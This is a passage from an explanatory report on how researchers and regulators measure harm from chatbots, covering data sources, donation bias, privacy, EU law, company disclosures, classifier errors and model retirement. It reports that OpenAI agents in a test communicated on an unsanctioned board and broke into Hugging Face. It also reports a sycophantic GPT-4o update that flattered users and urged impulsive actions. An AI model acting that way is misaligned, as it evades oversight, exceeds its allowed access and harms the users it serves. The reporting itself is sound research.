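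Market research firms pay people to let software record their browsing. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used such a panel from Comscore, which logs the address of each page request but not the prompts or replies. Since ChatGPT gives every conversation its own address, the study could count how many conversations each household opened. Of the 9,481 households that visited ChatGPT in a ten-month period, 5,265 opened a conversation while logged in. Panels can show how much people use a chatbot and which websites they visit before and after, but not what the chatbot said or which member of the household was typing. Browser panels also miss conversations in the phone app.

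Surveys can start from a random sample of the whole population, including people who have stopped using chatbots, and researchers can ask what happened after the conversation. But the results depend on participants remembering accurately and answering candidly. Survey figures can also differ from chat log figures without either being wrong, because one is a share of people and the other a share of conversations. Among Karnam and colleagues' participants, 45% said they used ChatGPT for medical advice, while health made up 10.1% of the logged conversations. In a diary study, participants record each use soon afterwards, for a week or two. They forget less and can note whether they followed the advice, but keeping the diary may change how they use the chatbot, and two weeks is too short to catch rare events.

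### Records from lawsuits

Courts can make a company produce conversations it would never publish. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. They were a random sample from about two years of use, which makes them more representative than any public dataset, but only the parties' lawyers and experts may read them.

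In injury cases, the complaint often quotes the chats. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, included long passages of his exchanges with ChatGPT in their complaint. Such documents record both a conversation and an injury, which hardly any other source does. But the plaintiffs' lawyers select the passages, and the cases come only from families who found the chats and were willing to sue.

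### How volunteers can distort a rate

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's users have had a dangerous conversation, and that researchers invite 100,000 users to donate their histories. If people who had such a conversation are angry and want to help, 5% of them might donate, compared with 1% of everyone else. The researchers would receive 50 histories with a dangerous conversation and 990 without, and would put the prevalence at 4.8%. If those people are ashamed instead and only 0.2% of them donate, the researchers would receive 2 such histories and 990 others, and would estimate 0.2%. In symbols, if p is the true prevalence and a and b are the donation rates of people with and without a dangerous conversation, the researchers will see

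pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Inviting ten times as many people would not help. It would narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

Researchers could correct the estimate if they knew a and b, but they can't read the histories of people who refuse. The best they can do is compare donors with non-donors on something they know about both. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) made this comparison among 767 people whose ChatGPT use was already on record from a first donation, 425 of whom went on to donate a second kind of data. The two groups used ChatGPT about equally often, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. This is reassuring about the second donation, but the comparison doesn't cover people who refused the first.

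*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats of their own choosing for an extra $20. Across the whole survey, heavier use was associated with higher well-being. That association disappeared in the analysis of the donors, which included a statistical correction for who had donated. The smaller sample and a different measure of companionship could explain part of the change, but someone who had seen only the donors' data would have missed the positive result.

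The public collections differ from one another even more. The table shows how often OpenAI's content filter flagged users' messages in each one. In WildChat, most of the flags were for sexual content. ShareGPT is an older collection of ChatGPT conversations.

| Collection | How a conversation got in | Share of user messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | The user published it through a browser extension | 0.16% |
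| ShareChat | The user created a public link | 2.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | The user tried models on a comparison site | 3.08% |
| WildChat | The user took free, anonymous access | 6.05% |

The highest rate is 38 times the lowest. Changes in the filter and in the models may explain some of the gap, and the LMSYS figure comes from a sample of only 1,000, but none of these rates can safely be treated as the rate for ChatGPT. The topics people discuss also vary by source. The Washington Post categorised 458 WildChat queries and found that 21% were creative writing and roleplay and 18% were homework, as reported by Willison (2024). A year later, the newspaper analysed 47,000 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and concluded that people "are overwhelmingly turning to the chatbot for advice and companionship" (quoted by Slashdot). Among Karnam and colleagues' donors, the most common subjects were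 health and finance.

### Privacy

Companies and their users both have an interest in keeping chats secret. It is harder to consent to sharing a chat history than to answering a survey, because few people remember everything they have typed. The people who donated their chats to Karnam and colleagues had used ChatGPT for almost two years on average.

Removing names only partly protects privacy, since the rest of the text may still reveal a lot about the writer. *WildChat* acknowledges that researchers could link one person's conversations through the scrambled internet addresses in the dataset. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) showed that AI systems can infer facts about donors from chat histories without direct identifiers. Its team collected information on Indian donors' caste but left it out of the analysis because it was so sensitive.

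Users can't consent on behalf of the partners, patients, employees and children they describe in chats, who don't know that the conversations exist. Ordinary messages raise the same problem. In *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026), a researcher sent years of private messages to Google's and OpenAI's systems without the other senders' explicit consent or an ethics review, and conceded that these were "substantial ethical limitations". Asking everyone who appears in 138,000 conversations would be impractical. A more realistic safeguard is to remove third parties' details before anyone reads the text, and to publish only totals.

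Publicly shared chats are the hardest case. Yan and colleagues argue that users created the links voluntarily, and that the team bypassed no login and removed personal details before releasing the data. But many users probably meant only to show a chat to a friend. OpenAI once let users make shared chats visible to search engines, but withdrew the option in the summer of 2025 (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). Search Engine Land reported that the company's reason was the risk of accidental oversharing. By then somebody had copied nearly 100,000 of the chats, including what appeared to be confidential contracts and people's accounts of their relationship problems (Cox, 2025, *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*). The OECD's *OpenAI Removes ChatGPT Sharing Feature After Private Conversations Indexed by Google*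 (2025), an entry in its AI Incidents Monitor, says the feature led to privacy breaches, so researchers who use such chats as evidence of harm are relying on a source that was itself harmful.

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. By that standard, counting how many shared chats mention medicines is easier to defend than printing one of them. Releasing the full text to strangers is harder to defend than either, and users who later delete their links can't recall the copies.

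The chats donated for *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) are kept on secure servers, will never be released and will be deleted within three years of the study's end. This strict protection is fair to the donors, but it will prevent other teams from checking the results against the original conversations.

### The European route

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with these duties, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as negative effects on minors, mental well-being, fundamental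 rights and elections.

The designation also brings OpenAI under Article 40, which gives researchers two kinds of access (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service's interface, and researchers at nonprofit organisations can use it without formal vetting. On a social network this includes posts, comments and view counts. ChatGPT displays almost no such data, because users see only their own conversations, so this provision will probably yield little.

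Article 40(4) goes further because it can cover data that isn't public. Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for OpenAI is Ireland. They have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show they can keep the data safe. The research must help to detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or to judge the company's measures against them. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the company. The company may ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security, but the regulator decides. Researchers would choose the question and a public body would grant access, which no AI company offers voluntarily.

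Researchers may be unable to request data on many ChatGPT conversations because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. In a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that answers prompts "including by searching the web". OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, but many conversations involve no search. According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the Digital Services Act should now apply when someone asks ChatGPT for the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when they go on to discuss whom to vote for. On this narrow reading, researchers could request data on false answers about the news but not on the months of intimate conversation that worry psychiatrists.

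Vermeulen and Lemoine see a way around this. Article 34(1) requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and they think the chat function arguably counts as one. Since Article 40(4) refers to the risks in Article 34(1), researchers could then ask for data about chats. Their case is stronger because search and chat share one text box, and because the Commission's list of risks includes mental well-being, which is hard to assess from search results alone. The Snapchat precedent weakens it, since the EU designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messaging, so part of a popular app can fall outside the rules. The legal scholar Tobias Mast adds that the DSA's drafters had in mind services that spread other people's content, whereas a chatbot also writes its own (Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*). He considers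 the designation defensible and thinks supervisors should look at how Europeans use ChatGPT. When he wrote, on September 2, the Commission had not yet published the decision.

Vermeulen and Lemoine also argue that even if the chat function doesn't count as a related system, the risk assessment should cover how OpenAI trains and designs its model, because this affects search answers. That could make documents about the model available, though not necessarily anyone's conversations.

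Experience with other companies suggests that access is possible but slow. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, draw readers away from news sites. In December 2025, two years after opening proceedings, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). If the Commission had to open one against OpenAI in January 2027, researchers could wait until the second half of 2028 or later for a ruling.

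## What companies disclose and how far it can be checked

Unless a regulator or court intervenes, the only figures covering all of a chatbot's users are those its developer chooses to publish, and most developers publish few.

### Scoring the companies' openness

Since 2023 a team of academics, now from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, has scored AI companies on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including LLMs. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company has made a particular fact public. Two team members score every indicator separately, and the company can then contest the result. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. They averaged about 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney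 14 each.

The companies disclosed especially little about the subjects that matter most for measuring harm. They earned 25% of the available points on usage data and 29% on impact, which includes who uses the model and in which products. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index team's scorecard for the company, gives OpenAI one of the five points for usage data, for its policy on keeping and deleting that data. OpenAI earned nothing for misuse incidents, because it gave the team no policy on how people can report them and when it publishes the results. It also missed the point for user feedback. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but OpenAI told the team it doesn't publish a summary of what users report.

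Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests that companies run on their own models. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. Only IBM released them for its tests of risks, and no company released them for tests of its safeguards.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much companies have changed. For 2025 the team wrote 55 new indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. It also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell from about 55 to 49. Some of that decline is real. OpenAI, for example, described in some detail in 2024 how it detects and punishes misuse, but disclosed much less in 2025. Scores also depend on whether companies complete their own reports. Those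 that did scored about twice as high as those the team had to research itself. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Even a perfect score would reveal little about harm. No indicator covers how many people a model has injured, although one covers an assessment of its benefits. The index also has no indicator for effects on mental health, a subject on which the team acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic. A more recent scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), gave three of nine companies a B+ or B− for information sharing and the other six a D+ or lower.

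### OpenAI's count of users in distress

The best-known figures any AI company has published about vulnerable users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025). It estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT.

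The announcement gives no head counts, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). At that scale, the announcement's figures imply about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with signs of heightened attachment. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

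These figures describe the users' condition, not ChatGPT's behaviour. Many of these people would have been ill or suicidal without ChatGPT, and some may have received good advice from it. The estimates indicate how many users are most vulnerable to a bad reply, but they don't establish any of the five links between output and injury.

OpenAI also published figures on the replies, but only as relative changes. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could be a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, which would be about 1.25 million messages a day at ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic. At that volume, ChatGPT would give 25,000 bad replies a day if it handled 2% of these messages badly, and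 1,250 if it handled 0.1% badly.

OpenAI's test results don't show how often its model fails to meet the company's standards in ordinary use. The updated GPT-5 met those standards in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. But OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that error rates on such tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

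Another reason for caution is that OpenAI wrote the definitions of a good reply, trained the model to follow them and then used them to measure the improvement. As a partial check, psychiatrists and psychologists from a network OpenAI had assembled compared more than 1,800 replies and judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how many replies they rejected. For example, two people who each rejected a fifth of the replies at random would agree 68% of the time.

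To check the 0.15% figure, an outsider would need:

- the full definition of an "explicit indicator", with examples of borderline cases
- the number of active users, and how OpenAI chose the conversations it analysed
- the share of flagged users whom clinicians confirm as real cases, and the share of real cases that the software misses
- a random sample of conversations that independent clinicians could classify afresh.

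OpenAI's announcement includes none of these. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations, but not the definitions or the error rates.

### Why small errors produce large miscounts

Nobody can read the chats of 800 million people, so a company has to rely on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. False alarms distort the classifier's counts of rare conditions, just as they do when testers use an LLM to score replies.

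If 700 of a million users (0.07%) really show signs of psychosis or mania, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would find 630 of them. With 99% specificity, it would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 9,990 people. Only about 6% of the flags would be right, and counting them would put the prevalence at 1.06%, about 15 times the true rate. These error rates are illustrative, and OpenAI's classifier may be far more accurate.

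OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, which compares its task to testing for a rare disease, but the announcement doesn't explain whether or how the company corrected for it. The correction itself is simple. If q is the share of users the classifier flags, s its sensitivity and f the share of unaffected users it flags by mistake, the true prevalence is

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the classifier flagged 0.07% of users, before any correction for errors, and caught 90% of affected users. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of unaffected users, the true prevalence would be 0.067%, or about 530,000 people. If it wrongly flagged 0.05%, the true prevalence would be 0.022%, or about 180,000 people. An outsider would therefore need to know the false alarm rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point to rely on the head count.

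Missed cases lower the estimate, and they are even harder to measure. In the example with a million users, the classifier misses 70 people among the 989,000 or so it doesn't flag, or about one in 14,000. Clinicians who read the chats of 10,000 unflagged users would probably find one case or none. Misses are likely in practice because signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", as OpenAI wrote in a post on how ChatGPT recognises context.

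OpenAI cautions that its estimates may change materially and that later ones may not be comparable. If its figure fell from 0.15% to 0.10% next year, the cause could be a healthier group of users, a different definition or a better classifier.

### Studies that only a company can run

Companies can also do much more with their logs than count flags. Anthropic's main tool for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It lets analysts see patterns in conversations without reading them. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into broader topics. Clio drops groups with too few users, and another automated check looks for personal information before anyone sees the results. When the researchers tested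 Clio on artificial chats with known topics, it recovered the right topics 94% of the time.

Anthropic has used Clio to publish findings from a million consumer conversations, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* calls the company a leader in openness about usage data. But Clio's privacy protections limit what it can show about harm. A dangerous pattern that affects only a handful of people may fall below the minimum group size. Outsiders also can't check the model's summaries against the original conversations.

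*Who's in Charge?*, a study published in early 2026 by Anthropic researchers and outside academics, comes closer to measuring harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for "disempowerment" in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025. By this they mean that a chatbot distorts someone's picture of reality or their value judgements, or leads them to act against their own values. They found severe potential for a distorted picture of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, and for actions against the person's own values in about one in 6,000.

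An outside team would struggle to study anything so rare. At a rate of one in 6,000, the 138,231 conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected from donors would contain about 23 cases. Anthropic could also compare conversations with users' ratings, and it found that users tended to rate the potentially disempowering ones more highly than others, which matters because developers use such ratings to improve their models. The logs also included a few cases in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later came back to say they regretted it.

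Those cases include a response and perhaps an injury, but the headline rates measure only the potential for harm. A Claude model judged Claude's conversations, so its errors affect the rates, just as errors in OpenAI's classifier affect OpenAI's estimates. The logs also contain no record of harm that people never mentioned to the chatbot. Most importantly, Anthropic chose to run and publish this study, and nobody outside the company can repeat it.

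### Company influence over what appears

In December 2025 Wired reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the negative economic effects of AI, such as job losses. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team felt a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company.

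OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded to these concerns in an internal memo, arguing that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects because it is responsible for putting the technology into the world. A spokesperson told Wired that the team does rigorous work, including on where disruption may arise.

A named economist's account is stronger evidence than anonymous complaints alone, but it doesn't show how many findings OpenAI withheld or whether those findings were sound. The memo is a weak denial, since a company can build solutions and still publish the evidence that people need them. Companies do sometimes release unwelcome results. Anthropic published the finding that users favour potentially disempowering conversations, and OpenAI took part in a trial with MIT that linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness. But outsiders can't tell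 what share of their unwelcome results these companies publish, because they don't know what else the companies have studied.

Medicine has a partial remedy for unpublished results. Researchers generally have to register drug trials publicly before they begin, so others can notice when the results never appear. If AI companies registered their studies of user harm this way, outsiders would at least know which questions the companies had asked.

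Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information. On 27 of the index's 100 indicators, Anthropic's only answer was that the information is proprietary and that secrecy protects its competitive advantage. Google argued that details of its computing power could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models. These arguments are reasonable for a model's design, but a rival would gain little from knowing how often a classifier wrongly flags users as suicidal.

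### Investigation by invitation

A company can let outsiders investigate an incident in its own systems. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

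Findings like these require records of what the agents wrote to one another, so an inquiry can happen only if the developer cooperates. OpenAI had a strong reason to invite an outside investigator because Hugging Face, a separate company, was a victim. A company has less reason to do so when a harm affects scattered users and nobody has noticed it.

### Disclosure by order

Governments can require companies to disclose information. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test for and monitor negative effects on children and teenagers, which outside researchers also want to know.

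In 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. According to CBS News, the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A company that receives a subpoena can't hand over only the statistics that make it look good. But what it hands over generally stays confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency sues, settles or publishes a report.

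Incident-reporting laws could produce evidence more regularly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report requested by the state's governor, recommended a system for reporting adverse events, meaning harms that occur once a model is in use. It argued that no safety policy can prevent all serious harm, and that existing regulators could act on many of the problems such reports revealed. Under a similar system, US drug companies already have to tell the Food and Drug Administration about serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days, even if it isn't certain that the drug caused them.

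The laws that California and New York went on to pass are much narrower than that.

| Law | What developers have to report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", such as harm from a catastrophic risk or a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
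| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours | State regulators |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | "Serious incidents", including a death or serious harm to someone's health | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer would not normally have to report that its chatbot had encouraged a user to take their own life. The same would be true if the chatbot had encouraged 60 users in separate conversations, because each would count as a separate incident.

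The industry's own plans also emphasize large-scale risks. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of leading developers, covers risks such as biological and cyber misuse and loss of control. In late 2025, evidence of voluntary reporting was patchy. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, though the company regularly published accounts of how criminals had tried to misuse Claude.

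The EU's definition is the most useful for studying ordinary harms, because one death is enough and the model may have contributed only indirectly. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine developers that don't comply. However, the deadline starts only once the developer has learned of the death and suspects a connection. The reports also go to officials, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that the AI Act requires developers to tell the public very little.

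From July 2027, another California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots, a category that may include ChatGPT, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The state will post the data online. The count won't measure injuries, and it could rise because more users are in distress, because the classifier has become better at detecting distress, or because it raises more false alarms. But this would be the first time a company had to publish a figure of this kind every year.

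## Why models change faster than studies appear

A company that publishes a figure once a year may replace its model several times between counts. Scientific papers often take more than a year to produce, so a model may change while a study is running, or the company may retire it before the results come out. Some harms take years to develop. Millions of people may also start using a product before anyone has measured how they were doing without it.

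### Changes under the same name

The best-known evidence that a model can change comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). The researchers put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they asked the models to think step by step and say whether a number was prime, using 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to four because the June version skipped the steps.

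They also ran a test more relevant to harm, asking both models 100 sensitive questions, such as a request for ways to make money illegally. GPT-4 directly answered 21 in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June. An audit in March would therefore have found about four times the June rate for GPT-4 and a quarter of the June rate for GPT-3.5.

The first version of the paper tested only primes, and many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that a model gains its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, while cheaper and more frequent fine-tuning determines how it behaves. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and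 the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that the only change was in which answer GPT-4 guessed.

The revised paper's data mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In June GPT-4 called 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite, so it was right about nearly every composite but only 2.4% of the primes. The March version, however, recognised 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, which is better than guesswork. The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or ended in five. None of this shows that GPT-4 had lost an ability, though that matters less to users, who are affected by how it behaves.

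Both teams could make the comparison because OpenAI had kept the two versions available as snapshots. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model that researchers can query again later. Its name often includes a date, as in gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Other names point to whichever version the company currently prefers. Google, for example, switched the model behind "gemini-flash-latest" in January 2026 and again in May.

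Even a specific model name may not identify which model produced a reply. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and since October 8 has automatically sent requests for it to its replacement, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team collecting replies in September and October could have recorded two models under one name without seeing an error message.

Consumer apps give researchers even less information about which version they are testing. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested five chatbots through their websites in March 2026. The researchers recorded the date and the displayed model name, but not the exact build, which some of the platforms don't show. Pandey and colleagues didn't record which build of Apple's model they tested or the operating system version. If a later test finds fewer invented answers, it will be hard to tell which update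 reduced them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some exposures end before researchers can begin to study them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version on April 28. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring.

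OpenAI traced the model's sycophancy partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

OpenAI admitted both the output and the exposure, but the response and the injury are almost unknown. To measure them, an outside team would have needed ethics approval, volunteers and a record of how those volunteers were doing beforehand, all within a few days. Researchers also can't easily recreate the exposure. The GPT-4o snapshots on OpenAI's current retirement schedule date from 2024. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, chatgpt-4o-latest, an API name that followed the version in the app, was scheduled to be removed on February 17, 2026. Donated chat histories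 from those days are probably the best source outsiders have left.

### Retirement

Companies retire old models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. Once a model is retired, nobody outside the company can repeat a study of it or test another explanation for the results. The table shows how long some models stay available through the API.

| Model | Released | Retired or replaced | Time available | Later requests |
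|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 months | Fail |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | Fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | Fail |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | Fail |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 9 weeks | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |
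| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 8 weeks | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

The two Gemini models are extreme cases. Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro available until December 1, 2026, when it began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash as well, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but previews may get only about two weeks. It announced the end of the GPT-4o snapshots three months ahead. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, which is too short for a team halfway through a year-long trial to finish.

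A company can also remove a model from its app long before removing it from the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on February 13, 2026, when it accounted for 0.1% of daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (ypyl, 2026). Its API snapshots remain available until January 14, 2027, so for eleven months researchers can study a model that few people still use.

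### How old the models in published studies are

Suppose a team chooses a model in January, gets ethics approval in March, finishes recruiting in June, collects its last data in September and submits a paper in December. If the journal takes four and a half months, the paper comes out in mid-April of the following year, more than 15 months after the team chose the model. If the team had chosen GPT-5 two months after its release, OpenAI would have retired the model by then.

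This invented calendar is close to what Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, found in 1,845 publications evaluating LLMs, about three-quarters of them on health. The newest model in each publication had a median age of 15.6 months when the publication appeared. Among publications whose model had an identifiable successor, the share that came out after the successor rose from 69% in 2023 to 97% in 2026.

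Faster journals would solve only part of the problem. Among the journal articles with usable dates, the median model was 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication then took a median of 137 days. For four-fifths of the articles published after a successor's release, the successor was already out when the manuscript arrived.

In medicine, the delay has grown. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched 11,628 records in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. About half named a model whose release the team could date. Among these, the average time from the model's release to the paper's publication rose from four months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. It would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023.

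Randomized trials are the best way to isolate a model's effect, but they tested the oldest models of any original research in the sample. The median age of the models tested was 21 months in trials and three months in preprints, which are papers researchers post online before peer review. Half of the 58 trials that named a model didn't specify the version.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in trials more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials. They found that 62% of the trials tested a model family with no new releases since 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of newer families, trials were no further behind than other designs, but that comparison rests on 22 trials. A trial planned in early 2023 also had few other families to choose from, so slower trials were more likely to test older models. The researchers assumed that a paper naming GPT-4 used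 the newest GPT-4 release available at publication, which understates some of the delay.

Both surveys mostly cover tests of how well models perform, and nobody seems to have made the same count for studies of harm. Studies that follow users for months are unlikely to appear sooner than performance tests.

The consequences of a delay depend on how fast the thing being measured is growing. If it doubles every T months and the results appear L months after the test, it has meanwhile grown by a factor of

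2^(L/T)

METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs for it, and uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that pace, the length grows about tenfold during a delay of one year and about twentyfold during Gabashvili's median delay of 15.6 months.

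These factors apply to the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete, not to harm. A model that can handle programming tasks ten times as long may be no more likely to flatter a depressed user, and may invent fewer court cases. The calculation matters most where the danger depends on a model's abilities, so a reassuring biology trial with mid-2025 models doesn't establish what late-2026 models make possible.

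### Slow harms and missing baselines

Some injuries build up slowly, such as the loss of a skill that someone no longer practises. A five-year study that started with GPT-5 in August 2025 would run for more than three and a half years after GPT-5's retirement. Its participants would use several models, which could make a harmful one hard to identify. Suppose they use five models for a year each, and one of these raises the yearly risk of some injury from 1% to 2%. The total risk over the five years would rise from 4.9% to 5.9%, an increase of only about a fifth, even though that model doubled the yearly risk.

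Such a study could still measure the effect of using chatbots in general, which is what parents and schools mostly need to know. To link an injury to a particular model version, researchers would also need participants' chat histories to see which model each person used and when.

A baseline is a measurement from before people started using a product. ChatGPT gained its 800 million weekly users in under three years, and most of them had not taken part in any study before they started using it. Institutions were already recording some outcomes, such as exam results and hospital admissions, but nobody was counting how many people confided in a chatbot or built a delusion around one. People who still don't use chatbots are a poor substitute for a baseline, because they may differ from users in age, income and other respects. Researchers can get a baseline for the next product or feature only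 if they measure people before its release.

### Which findings expire

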